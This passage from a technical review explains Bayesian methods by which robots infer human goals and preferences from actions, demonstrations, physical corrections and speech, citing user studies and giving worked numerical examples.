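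Once the network is ready, the robot must infer which values of z fit the person it is watching. One method is *variational inference*, which here fits a separate Gaussian to each element of z and updates the Gaussians after every action. It is slow and cannot represent two distinct explanations of the same behaviour. For the other method, which skips z, Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 policies, simulated a trajectory from each, and trained a transformer, a network that processes sequences, to predict the next action from the trajectory so far.

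### Tests in a gridworld and a cooking game

In the first test, simulated people walked back and forth around an obstacle, carrying apples from a tree to a basket. Each person had a usual way round in each direction and followed it between 50% and 100% of the time. Each model was scored by *cross-entropy*, the average of −log P for the actions the person took, so lower is better. As expected, the policy distribution did best with the most consistent walkers. It also beat the noisily rational model for walkers who chose a side at random each time, because it learned that they never turned back halfway, while the noisily rational model kept treating that as possible.

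The second test used recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recordings covered three kitchen layouts (Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination), and each lasted about three minutes. The models predicted every action from the ones before it. One baseline was *behaviour cloning*, which learns to imitate people from other recordings of the same layout. The other two were the noisily rational model and a policy trained to play optimally with itself.

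In all three layouts, the optimal policy and the noisily rational model predicted no better than random guessing. The policy distribution with the transformer predicted nearly as well as behaviour cloning, even though it was trained without any human recordings. Variational inference did worse than the transformer.

The comparison with random guessing needs care because most recorded actions were "stay", in which the player does nothing, so a model can score well by predicting inactivity. For this reason, a version of Laidlaw and Dragan's method with no information about the reward rivalled behaviour cloning. When they removed the "stay" actions, that version predicted poorly and the noisily rational model improved, but the policy distribution and behaviour cloning still predicted better. The noisily rational model and the policy distribution both used β = 10, which Laidlaw and Dragan chose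 because lower values led to almost no reward in the game, not because it fitted the players. The noisily rational model guesses at random when β = 0, so fitting β to the recordings could only have helped it.

Another result makes it less clear why the transformer did so well. When the researchers shortened z from 1,000 numbers to 100, variational inference got worse but the transformer did not. They then searched for the values of z that best fitted the human recordings, and even these predicted the recordings less well than the transformer did. A Bayesian average over policies cannot give a recording a higher probability than the best policy in the average does. Unless the search missed that policy, the transformer was doing something other than Bayesian inference over the network's policies. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that it may be good at predicting behaviour unlike its training data.

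They also trained programs to play alongside a simulated partner, a behaviour-cloning model of held-out human players, but did not test any of the programs with real people. Programs trained with partners from the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with a noisily rational partner, but did not always match those trained with a behaviour-cloned partner, for example in Forced Coordination. Giving the programs a memory of the partner's past actions made little difference. The benefit may therefore have come more from practising with varied partners than from adapting to one, although the researchers note that programs with memory are harder to train.

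### From predicting actions to inferring goals

The players' reward was known in all these experiments, since everyone was trying to deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better prediction to lead to better reward inference, but leave reward inference for later work. They argue that if the noisily rational model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot infer the correct reward from behaviour.

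This conclusion is too strong. To infer a goal, a robot needs only the relative probability of the actions under each goal. A model that assigns almost no probability to people standing still will have a very high cross-entropy if they often do, but if that probability is the same under every goal, it cancels in Bayes' rule. A distribution over policies can also predict well by attributing more behaviour to habit, but that behaviour then provides less evidence about the goal.

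The calculation itself is straightforward to write down. For each possible reward θ, the robot averages the probability of the observed actions over all policies:

P(a₁, a₂, … | θ) = ∫ π(a₁ | s₁) π(a₂ | s₂) … p(π | θ) dπ

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) derived the posterior over rewards in this general form more than a decade before the Boltzmann policy distribution was introduced. In its algorithms, however, the reward and an unknown β fully determine the policy, so the robot can learn how careful a person is but not which mistakes they repeat.

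In a companion paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead start by inferring a distribution over policies from the behaviour alone. For each sampled policy and each candidate reward, they compute the policy's largest loss from any starting state, relative to the best policy. A prior on the size of this loss then gives the posterior over rewards. They consider this prior more natural than assuming an exponential rule for actions. On a simulated task with five states, the method learned more efficiently than their exponential model when it had plenty of data, but they did not test it on people.

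With the Boltzmann policy distribution, the same integral equals the product of the step-by-step predictions, so a transformer trained for each goal could supply the likelihood. Training would take a lot of computation. Laidlaw and Dragan used about 50 million simulated time steps to learn the policies for one kitchen with one reward, and inferring goals would require either repeating this for every candidate goal or training one network that takes the goal as an input.

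*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) infers rewards and policies together, with a separate Gaussian prior on each. The prior on policies is centred on equal probabilities for all actions, so unlike the Boltzmann distribution, it doesn't favour policies with higher rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses examples with known rewards to learn a direct mapping from behaviour to rewards, so researchers don't have to specify people's habits in advance.

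*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that had to infer an unknown goal while working with real people. It helped them build houses in Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible designs. The researchers trained the assistant with a model of the builder that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people, rather than with the Boltzmann policy distribution. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human.

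Laidlaw and colleagues also compared models of the builder who knows the design. A policy that approximates the noisily rational model had a cross-entropy of 12.23 on people building alone, while the best imitation model had 1.89. Imitation models with memory of earlier actions predicted people better than those given only the current state. The researchers note that a model with memory can represent a mixture of different people's policies, which is also the purpose of the policy distribution. The results support using a person's history, but do not show whether a prior over policies improves goal inference.

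### Habit or preference

When the robot doesn't know the reward, a person who keeps taking route A may be doing so out of habit, or may like the route for a reason the robot's reward leaves out, such as a park along the way. Suppose the robot gives equal prior probability to the person preferring A and preferring B, with the same strength of preference as before.

| Probability that the person prefers A | After one day on A | After four days on A | After very many days on A |
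|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices | 88% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Policy distribution, α = 0.2 | 80% | 86% | 88% |

A robot that assumes independent choices counts each morning as new evidence and is soon almost certain. A robot that uses the policy distribution never becomes more than 88% confident, however long it watches, because it treats perfect consistency as a single choice between two policies. The limit again depends on the scale of J. If J covers ten commutes, the odds in favour of a preference for A can rise to e²⁰ to one, and habit is no longer a plausible alternative explanation. The robot's conclusion therefore depends on how strongly it assumes reward shapes habits, and it cannot check that assumption by watching the same commute. This is one case of the general problem, noted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that many rewards can produce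 the same behaviour.

A change in circumstances is more informative because it can distinguish a habit from a desire that had produced the same behaviour. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food, and the researcher later paired the food with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing the lever, but rats with extensive training carried on out of habit, although the food was no longer worth having.

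Gershman and colleagues also tested whether people allow for habits when they predict others' behaviour. They showed 264 adults a map on which somebody took the shortest way home either two or eight times before a new shortcut opened. The share who predicted that the person would take the shortcut was 94% after two repetitions and 86% after eight. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have inferred a preference for the old route instead of a habit. Participants may also have underestimated habit, since most people in a virtual-maze study that the paper cites overlooked half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions.

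A robot could use the same idea when roadworks make route A much longer. If the person knows about the roadworks and still takes A, habit becomes more plausible, though a strong enough liking for A would also explain the choice. The robot also needs a model of what happens to habits when the reward changes. Laidlaw and Dragan's definition covers one environment with one reward, so it doesn't specify whether the person keeps their old policy or chooses a new one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Laidlaw and Dragan's method, like others that model people's errors, assumes that a person's policy stays fixed over time. This assumption fails for someone who takes A for four days because they haven't yet discovered B.

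### Rationality that depends on the state

People can also be careful in some places and careless in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, represents this by letting β vary with the state:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) c(s; θ))

The sum covers the states along the trajectory, and c is the cost of each. This is much simpler than a distribution over policies, but the behaviour depends only on the product of β and c. If a person often carries a mug over a laptop, the robot therefore can't tell whether they don't mind the risk (low c) or are careless near the laptop (low β).

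Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a goal but are careless in different places. He writes both β and c as weighted sums of features, so the cost is the factor that everybody's behaviour has in common. The method needs this restriction, because if β could be any function of the state, doubling the cost near the laptop and halving everybody's β there would leave every prediction unchanged. The method also fails if everybody is careless in the same places.

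The formula also predicts that people will be drawn to the states where they are least competent, because lowering β in a state reduces the penalty for passing through it. Letting β vary in the single-action form avoids this problem if the robot uses ordinary Q-values, because a low β then makes the choice of action more random without making the state more attractive.

The evidence for the method is very limited. Lerner reports that it seemed to recover the parameters of simulated agents in a gridworld, but these agents followed his own model, and he did not compile rigorous results. He also planned to infer people's goals after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a motion and compare the results with those from a constant β, but he did not run this experiment because he had not collected human data in the gridworld.

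## Inferring preferences from demonstrations and corrections

A person can teach a robot arm how to carry a mug by guiding it through the whole motion, which is a *demonstration*, or by pushing it while it moves on its own, which is a *correction*. The robot often knows already where the mug has to go. It still has to infer how the person wants it to get there, and for that it uses the reward weights:

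R(ξ; θ) = θ·Φ(ξ)

Φ(ξ) contains each feature's total along the motion, and the dot denotes their weighted sum. Because the weights are continuous, the robot's belief about them is a probability density over a space with one dimension for each feature.

### An integral inside an integral

For one demonstration, Bayes' rule with the trajectory-space form gives

P(θ | ξ) = [P(θ) exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)] / ∫ [P(θ′) exp(β θ′·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ′)] dθ′

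Statisticians call a posterior like this *doubly intractable*. The outer integral is over all the weights θ′ the person might have. Its integrand contains Z, an integral over all the trajectories the person might have chosen, and Z has a different value for each θ′.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo*, the kind of sampling that Ramachandran and Amir used, removes the outer integral by visiting weights in proportion to their posterior probability. In one version, the *Metropolis-Hastings* algorithm, the robot proposes new weights θ′ close to its current weights θ and moves there with a probability equal to the ratio of their posteriors, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1:

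P(θ′ | ξ) / P(θ | ξ) = [P(θ′) / P(θ)] × exp(β (θ′ − θ)·Φ(ξ)) × Z(θ) / Z(θ′)

The outer integral cancels, but Z(θ) and Z(θ′) remain. Ramachandran and Amir didn't face this problem because they scored single actions. Errors in Z also compound across demonstrations. With K independent demonstrations, the last factor becomes (Z(θ)/Z(θ′))^K, so if the approximate ratio is off by 10% for one demonstration, it is off by a factor of almost seven for 20.

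### Ignoring, sampling or maximising

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, group the existing treatments of Z into three. Some methods leave it out, some estimate it from sampled trajectories, and some replace it with its largest term. To compare them, they use an example small enough to solve exactly. A robot arm can hold a cup at any angle s from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical), and a person demonstrates one angle. The reward is

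r(s, θ) = −5 cos θ · (s + 1) − sin θ · (π/2 − s)

The robot considers two values of θ with equal priors. If θ = 0, the reward is −5(s + 1), so the person wants the cup horizontal. If θ = π/2, the reward is −(π/2 − s), so the person wants the cup vertical. The table shows the probability of "horizontal" calculated from these formulas for two demonstrations.

| | Held at 0°, β = 1 | Held at 0°, β = 5 | Held at 15°, β = 1 | Held at 15°, β = 5 |
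|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Z | 95% | over 99.9% | 80% | 83% |
| Z left out | 3% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| Maximum in place of Z | 83% | over 99.9% | 50% | 50% |

Without Z, the robot infers that the person wants the cup vertical even when they hold it perfectly horizontal. The "vertical" reward always scores higher because it never falls below about −1.6, while the "horizontal" reward never rises above −5. A larger β makes the mistake worse.

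Hoegerman and Losey also ask when Z is the same for every θ, so that it can safely be left out. They state that, for a linear reward whose weight vector has length 1, this happens exactly when the features of all possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero. The precise condition is that trajectories are spread around zero in the same way in every direction. A filled ball would also satisfy this, but a sphere with most of its trajectories crowded on one side would not. Features such as height and path length are never negative, so they can't be centred on zero unless the designer shifts them, and even then they are unlikely to be spread evenly.

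The sampling method draws N trajectories uniformly from all possible trajectories and averages exp(βR) over them. This average estimates Z divided by the volume of the trajectory space, which doesn't depend on θ and so cancels. The estimate approaches the true value as N grows, but it can be poor when β is high, because nearly all of Z then comes from a small region that the sample may miss. At β = 5, most of the "horizontal" integral comes from angles within about 0.04 radians of zero, and ten random angles all miss that range 77% of the time. When they do, the robot underestimates Z for "horizontal" and becomes too confident in "horizontal".

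Replacing Z with its largest term, exp(βR) for the best trajectory, gives the excess-cost rule, which is Laplace's method without the determinant. Hoegerman and Losey prove that the error in the posterior goes to zero as β goes to infinity, and that in this limit the maximum is at least as accurate as a sampled average. In the cup example, averaging ten samples was more accurate at β = 0.5, and using the maximum was more accurate at β = 5. They note that the crossover point depends on the problem.

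The proof replaces the integral with a sum over the best trajectory and a fixed number of others, so it misses an exception. At 15°, the demonstration falls short of the best reward by 1.31 under both hypotheses, so the maximum gives 50% at every β. The exact answer approaches 83% as β grows, because the "horizontal" reward falls off five times as steeply, which makes a person who wants the cup horizontal five times as likely to hold it at an angle with that shortfall. At any other angle, one hypothesis has a larger shortfall, and β multiplies the difference until the factor of five no longer matters. But if two hypotheses share the same best motion, as with the relaxed and the careful person carrying a mug, a higher β doesn't reduce the error when the mug is exactly on the line. The maximum is a good choice when people are precise and the hypotheses have clearly different best motions.

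### Double Metropolis-Hastings

Hoegerman and Losey's own method, which they take from recent work in statistics, arranges for Z to cancel so that the robot never has to estimate it. With one demonstration ξ, each round has four steps:

1. The robot proposes new weights θ′ near its current weights θ.
2. It simulates a trajectory ξ′ that a person with weights θ′ might have produced. To do this, it starts from the demonstration and runs a Metropolis-Hastings algorithm over trajectories, repeatedly proposing a small change and accepting it with probability exp(β × change in reward), or with certainty if the reward rises. Z isn't needed here because θ′ stays fixed.
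3. It computes the ratio [P(θ′)/P(θ)] × exp(β [R(ξ; θ′) − R(ξ′; θ′)]) / exp(β [R(ξ; θ) − R(ξ′; θ)]).
4. It moves to θ′ with a probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1.

The name comes from the sampler over trajectories that runs inside the sampler over weights. The ratio in step 3 contains no normaliser because it multiplies the usual ratio of posteriors by P(ξ′ | θ)/P(ξ′ | θ′), which brings in Z(θ′)/Z(θ) and cancels the factor Z(θ)/Z(θ′). In effect, the robot compares the real demonstration with a simulated one under both sets of weights. If ξ′ is an exact sample from the model for θ′, then exp(βR(ξ′; θ))/exp(βR(ξ′; θ′)) equals Z(θ)/Z(θ′) on average, so a single simulated trajectory gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the factor that the robot can't compute.

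Suppose the person holds the cup at 0°, β is 1, and the robot's current hypothesis is "vertical". The robot proposes "horizontal" and simulates an angle of 0.2 radians, typical of a person who wants the cup horizontal. The real demonstration is better than the simulated one by 1.0 under "horizontal" and worse by 0.2 under "vertical". The ratio is therefore e^1.2, or about 3.3, so the robot switches to "horizontal". If it had left out Z, the ratio would have been 0.03, and the robot would almost certainly have kept the wrong hypothesis.

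If the inner sampler ran long enough to produce perfect samples, the visited weights would eventually follow the exact posterior. In practice, the designer has to choose how long to run each sampler. In the cup example, the method took 20% longer than sampling or maximising for the same number of rounds. When there are K demonstrations, the published rule uses one simulated trajectory for all of them. The normalisers still cancel, but the guarantee of reaching the exact posterior requires a separate simulated trajectory for each demonstration, because the average of a K-th power is not the K-th power of the average.

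Hoegerman and Losey tested the four treatments on simulated people in three tasks with two features each: pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. In each task, 100 simulated people with random weights gave three demonstrations, either noisily (β = 5) or consistently (β = 25). The robot's error was the distance between the true weights and the average of its estimates. Ignoring Z produced the largest error in every task, and Double Metropolis-Hastings produced the smallest at both levels of β. For noisy people pushing the box, its error was significantly lower than that from ignoring Z (t(99) = 7.8), maximising (t(99) = 3.7) or sampling (t(99) = 3.0). The simulated people followed the noisily rational model exactly, so these results don't test the model itself.

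Ten people then corrected a real robot arm in three tasks with three or four features. Hoegerman and Losey showed them the motion they had to teach, so the true weights were known. They also compared assuming that the corrections were independent with assuming that each built on the one before. The second assumption reduced the error for all the methods. The paper gives p < 0.001 for this difference, but the reported statistic, F(1,29) = 10.1, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004, which is still significant. Under the second assumption, Double Metropolis-Hastings had lower error than each of the other methods, and the motions planned from its estimates were closer to what the participants had tried to teach (p < 0.001 for both).

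### A push as evidence

The samplers need many rounds, which is acceptable after a demonstration but too slow while someone is pushing on a moving arm. Most robots treat such a push as a disturbance. Under *impedance control*, the arm behaves as if a spring joined it to its planned path, so it gives way when pushed and returns to the same path when released. A person who wants the mug lower has to hold it down until the motion ends.

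*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) treats a person's push on the robot as evidence about the person's reward weights, θ. It starts with a policy-space likelihood, in which a push is probable if the combined torque of person and robot has a high Q-value. Computing Q-values for every possible θ would take too long, so the method converts each push into a whole trajectory and uses a trajectory-space likelihood instead.

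The robot plans a trajectory ξ_R that is optimal for its current estimate of the weights. When the person pushes, it bends this trajectory into the one it assumes they intended:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ A⁻¹ U_H

U_H contains the torque of the push at the current moment and zeros at all other times. The matrix A links each point of the path to its neighbours, so the push bends a smooth stretch of the path while the endpoints stay fixed, and μ sets how far it bends. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that if ordinary distance were used in place of A, only the point the person pushed would move.

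From here on it is simpler to use cost weights, so that a higher weight means the person wants less of a feature. The model assumes that the intended trajectory has a low cost but also stays close to the planned one, since pushing takes effort. With β absorbed into the weights,

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) = exp(−θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) / ∫ exp(−θ·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²) dξ

Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the integral with Laplace's method, expanding around ξ_R. At that point the effort term is zero, so the height of the peak is exp(−θ·Φ(ξ_R)), and this is the only part they keep:

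P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(−θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

This is cruder than the full method because it drops the determinant and treats ξ_R as the peak for every θ, although ξ_R is optimal only for the robot's current estimate. Both shortcuts cause little error if λ is large, because the effort term then accounts for most of the curvature and keeps the peak close to ξ_R.

The prior is a Gaussian with variance α around the robot's initial weights θ₀. Taking logarithms, adding up the corrections so far and leaving out terms without θ gives the quantity to maximise:

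−Σ θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

Its gradient is zero when θ = θ₀ − α Σ [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]. Each new correction adds one term to the sum, so the robot can update its estimate without storing the earlier ones:

θ_new = θ_old − α (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

If a push lowers the height feature from 0.8 to 0.5, and α is 1, the cost weight on height rises by 0.3. The robot then replans the rest of the motion with the new weights and carries the mug lower without further help. The update takes one subtraction per feature, and most of the computing time goes into replanning. When nobody pushes, ξ_H equals ξ_R and the weights stay the same, so the robot doesn't treat the absence of a push as approval.

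In Losey and colleagues' method, the robot replans from the original starting point rather than from where the person has pushed the arm. If the new path always began at the arm's current position, the person would feel no resistance and couldn't tell by touch whether the robot had understood the correction.

Bajcsy and colleagues note that this rule matches two earlier learning algorithms, online maximum margin planning and coactive learning, if one treats the bent trajectory as a new demonstration or as the old trajectory with one corrected point. In deriving the rule, they also state the assumptions under which it is approximately Bayesian.

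### Does learning from pushes help?

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The arm began each task with the wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Participants saw the motion they had to teach and tried to achieve it with as little pushing as possible. They did each task twice with a robot that learned and twice with one that used impedance control alone.

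With the learning robot, participants used less force (F(1,116) = 86.29), spent less time pushing (F(1,116) = 75.52) and got motions closer to the target (F(1,116) = 21.85; all p < 0.0001). They also filled in a questionnaire with a seven-point scale (higher is better).

| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
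| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| The robot's response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in the last row is not significant. One participant said the learning robot seemed to fall into another mode if pushed hard enough. The baseline could not learn, so the study shows that learning from pushes is worthwhile, but not that this approximation is better than others. Each task had only one unknown weight, so the robot never had to infer which feature a push was meant to correct.

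Losey and colleagues studied corrections that change more than one feature by accident. A person who pushes the arm down to bring a cup closer to the table often tilts the cup unintentionally, and the update then also lowers the cost weight on tilting. They call this unintended learning. To reduce it, they assume that each correction concerns a single feature and update only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a simulation with a noisy person, this reduced the average number of time steps with corrections from 5.24 to 3.56.

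They then compared the two rules with 12 people and a real arm. Updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction for both the cup's angle (F(1,81) = 44.91) and its height (F(1,81) = 22.02). When both weights were wrong at the start, the final estimate was also better. When only the height weight was wrong, the cup's angle ended closer to the target, but its height ended significantly further from it. This is probably because the robot updated only the tilt weight whenever a downward push tilted the cup more than it lowered it. Participants thought the one-feature robot was less likely to learn the wrong thing, but they didn't push it any less.

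### Corrections that belong together

The online update treats each push as independent evidence, which can badly mislead it when a person can fix only one thing at a time. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so they move the bag by pushing one arm sideways, which squeezes or stretches the bag, and then pushing the other arm to restore its shape. Taken alone, the first push suggests that the person doesn't mind squashing the groceries.

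Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of K corrections at once. Their *accumulated evidence* is

D(θ) = Σ α^(K−t) R(ξ_H at correction t; θ) − γ Σ (effort of correction t)²

Here α is a decay factor that gives earlier corrections less weight, and γ sets how much effort matters. The sum includes the intermediate trajectories as well as the last one, because people try not to make the trajectory much worse on the way to improving it. The likelihood is exp(D(θ)) divided by exp(D*(θ)), where D*(θ) is the best score any sequence of K corrections could have achieved for that θ. As before, the maximum replaces Z, but here it is taken over sequences of corrections.

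An example shows why the comparison matters. Suppose a person loses 4 points for having the bag on the wrong side and 1 point for the effort of each push. A person who cares about the groceries loses another 5 points while the arms are out of line. The first arm determines which side the bag is on. Each push either moves an arm all the way or doesn't happen, and nothing decays. The person pushes the first arm and then the second. The table shows how far these pushes fall short of the best available option.

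| | Cares about the groceries | Doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| First push alone | 2 | 0 |
| Second push alone | 0 | 1 |
| Both pushes as a sequence | 0 | 1 |

For a person who cares about keeping the arms aligned, the first push looks like a mistake, because it scores −6 and doing nothing would score −4. If the robot judges each push separately and adds the shortfalls, it assigns a 27% probability that the person cares. But the two pushes together are the best such a person could do, since the bag can't be moved without briefly misaligning the arms. A person who didn't care would have stopped after the first push. If the robot judges the pushes as a sequence, it therefore assigns a 73% probability that the person cares.

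Finding D* is difficult because the robot has to choose both when and how to push. Li and colleagues sample the timings at random and use gradients to optimise the pushes for each sample. They do this for each candidate θ before the task starts and store the results. During the task, the robot only has to compute D for the corrections it has received.

Li and colleagues tested the method on nine people who corrected two real arms carrying a bag, with five attempts each. The robot had to identify the right weights among three candidates, and did so in 82% of attempts when it scored the corrections as a sequence. Treating the corrections as independent gave 31%, which is no better than guessing, and using only the final trajectory gave 53%. In a web-based navigation task with 15 people, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence with one robot to correct, but much less so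 with two. The sequence is therefore most useful when people can't fix everything at once, and Li and colleagues chose the bag task to have that property.

### Adding what the person says

Speech can also clarify a physical correction. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the online update to people who correct a robot and speak at the same time. In one example, a driver nudges a semi-autonomous car away from some traffic cones. The nudge also moves the car off the centre of its lane, so the nudge alone suggests that the driver cares less about staying in lane. Saying "Stay far from the cones!" makes it clear that the driver is correcting the car's distance from the cones.

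One language model takes as input the utterance, the change in features caused by the push and the robot's current weights, and marks which features the person is talking about. A second model then outputs a shift m for each weight, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Specifying a probability for every sentence a person might say would be impractical, so Abi Nader and colleagues treat m as a noisy measurement of the true shift, with a Gaussian error whose variance s² is small when the confidence is high. The first model's marks set the prior variance v of each weight, which is large for the features the person mentioned and close to zero for the rest.

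The push contributes the same linear term as before, so the log posterior is quadratic and has an exact peak. In cost weights, and writing ΔΦ for the change in a feature, each weight changes by

[v / (v + s²)] × m + [s² / (v + s²)] × (−v ΔΦ)

This is a weighted average of the shift the language model outputs and the shift the push alone would produce. Suppose the push lowers closeness to cones by 0.3 and raises deviation from the lane by 0.3. With v = 1, the push alone would raise the cone weight by 0.3 and lower the lane weight by 0.3. If the language model outputs a shift of +0.8 for the cone weight, with s² = 0.25, that weight rises by 0.70. The lane was not mentioned, so its v might be 0.01, and its weight falls by at most 0.003.

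In simulated driving past a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08, compared with 0.59 from pushes alone and 0.30 from pushes plus the marks. The error is the mean squared difference after scaling both sets of weights to the same length. In a simulated arm task, the error fell from 0.102 to 0.044, a reduction of 56%, although the paper's abstract gives over 70% for both domains. In both simulations, leaving the push out of the formula and using only the language model's shift worked about as well as the full method, but the language model's prompt still included the change in features. The full method can therefore count the push twice, once directly and once through the proposed shift.

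In a test with real speech, fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice. This time the full method had significantly lower error than both language alone (p = 0.015) and pushes alone (p = 0.040). Participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature, and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. They ranked the full method above both alternatives and found it more understandable and collaborative than pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. Recording, transcribing and interpreting each utterance took about three to six seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels roughly 40 to 80 metres. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to bring this below a second.

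### Full posteriors and single estimates

These methods differ in how much of the posterior the robot keeps after processing the evidence. In another example, *Learning Task Skills and Goals Simultaneously from Physical Interaction* (Chen, Mun and colleagues, 2023), a person guides a robot as it pours, and the robot infers how much the person wants poured. When Chen and colleagues described the method, they had planned a user study but not yet run it.

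| Method | What the robot keeps |
|---|---|
| Hoegerman and Losey | A sample from the posterior over continuous weights |
| Li and colleagues | A probability for each of a few candidate sets of weights |
| Chen and colleagues | A probability for each of a set of possible amounts |
| Bajcsy and colleagues | The most probable weights |
| Abi Nader and colleagues | The most probable weights |

A single estimate of the preference weights loses information when a correction has more than one explanation. If a push moves a mug lower and further from a laptop, the person may want the mug closer to the table or further from the laptop. The online update raises both weights, whereas a full posterior could show that a high value for either one is enough to explain the push.

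Bajcsy and colleagues keep only the most probable weights because θ is continuous and their original likelihood isn't Gaussian. Their approximation makes the posterior Gaussian, so the robot could keep all of it without extra computation, but it would gain very little. The approximate log-likelihood is linear in θ, so it moves the centre of the Gaussian but never changes its width. After 100 consistent corrections, the variance would still be α, its initial value. The approximation removes the curvature of log Z(θ), which contains the information that should make the robot more certain. In QuickLAP, a confident utterance narrows the posterior, but the next correction starts again from a prior whose width depends only on the new utterance.

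Losey and colleagues compared keeping a single estimate with keeping a full belief, in a simulation simple enough to make the full belief practical. A point robot moved in a plane, and the unknown weight was either 0 or 1. When the simulated person followed the assumed model, the robot's normalised *regret*, the reward it lost compared with the ideal motion, was 0.55 with the full belief and 0.62 with the single estimate updated online. Both did far better than impedance control. But a single number can represent the whole belief about one weight with two possible values, so this test could not measure what the robot loses when several features explain the same push.

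## Updating beliefs while the person acts

A robot that helps during a movement has to revise its belief many times before the movement ends. *Recursive Bayesian filtering* lets it do so without going back over the whole history. The posterior from one moment becomes the prior for the next, so the robot stores only its current belief and combines it with the newest action:

b_t(g) ∝ P(a_t | s_t, g) × Σ P(g | g′) b_{t−1}(g′)

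Here b_t(g) is the probability of goal g after the action at time t. The sum carries the old belief forward, allowing for the probability P(g | g′) that a person who wanted g′ a moment ago now wants g. The likelihood of the new action then raises or lowers each goal's probability. If goals never change, the sum equals the old belief, and the filter multiplies the likelihoods of all the actions so far.

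### When the person changes their mind

Each update multiplies a goal's probability by the likelihood of the person's latest move. A probability near zero therefore recovers slowly, because new moves have to offset the effect of earlier ones. Including a small chance that the person switches goals at every step prevents this by keeping every probability away from zero. For example, if the two possible goals are a cup and a box and the chance of switching is 2%, the box's probability is at least 2% before each update, however strong the earlier evidence for the cup.

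The table shows what happens when ten moves each favour the cup by three to one and the person then turns to the box with equally clear moves.

| Chance of switching at each move | Belief in the cup after ten moves | Moves until the box is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.998% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 99.95% | 6 |
| 2% | 99.0% | 3 |
| 20% | 89% | 1 |

A high switching probability makes the robot more sensitive to stray movements. At 20%, the probability it gives the cup never exceeds 89%, and one stray movement is enough to make the box seem more likely. At 2%, one stray movement raises the probability of the box to only about 8%.

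The right switching probability also depends on how often the robot updates. A 2% chance of switching goals at each move gives an 18% chance of at least one switch in ten moves. If the robot updates 30 times a second, a 2% chance per update gives a 45% chance of at least one switch every second, which is far too high for most reaching tasks. A fixed rate is also a simplification, since people are more likely to switch goals just after finishing one.

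### Combining several kinds of evidence

Jain and Argall's filter uses this recursion and combines several observations at each step, such as the hand's distance from each object and the direction of the joystick. It multiplies their likelihoods:

P(o₁, o₂ | g) = P(o₁ | g) P(o₂ | g)

If the distance favours the cup by two to one and the joystick favours the box by four to one, the combined evidence favours the box by two to one. Jain and Argall found in user studies that combining observations improved the inference and the performance of shared control. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the observations are independent given the goal. That is doubtful when the joystick moves the arm, because a push and the change in distance it causes are partly the same evidence, which the filter counts twice.

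Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, use the same recursion with a likelihood based on similarity. For each goal, a trained policy proposes the actions the robot would take. The filter scores the person's command by

exp(γ × similarity over the last six steps + (1 − γ) × similarity now)

The first similarity is the cosine between two summaries of recent commands, which a small neural network produces from a six-step window. The second is the cosine of the angle between the person's current command and the robot's, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The weight γ balances steadiness against speed. Using only the current direction makes the belief jump with every tremor, while using only the six-step comparison makes it slow to follow a change of goal. Because each command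 stays in the window for six successive updates, the filter treats overlapping evidence as if it were new.

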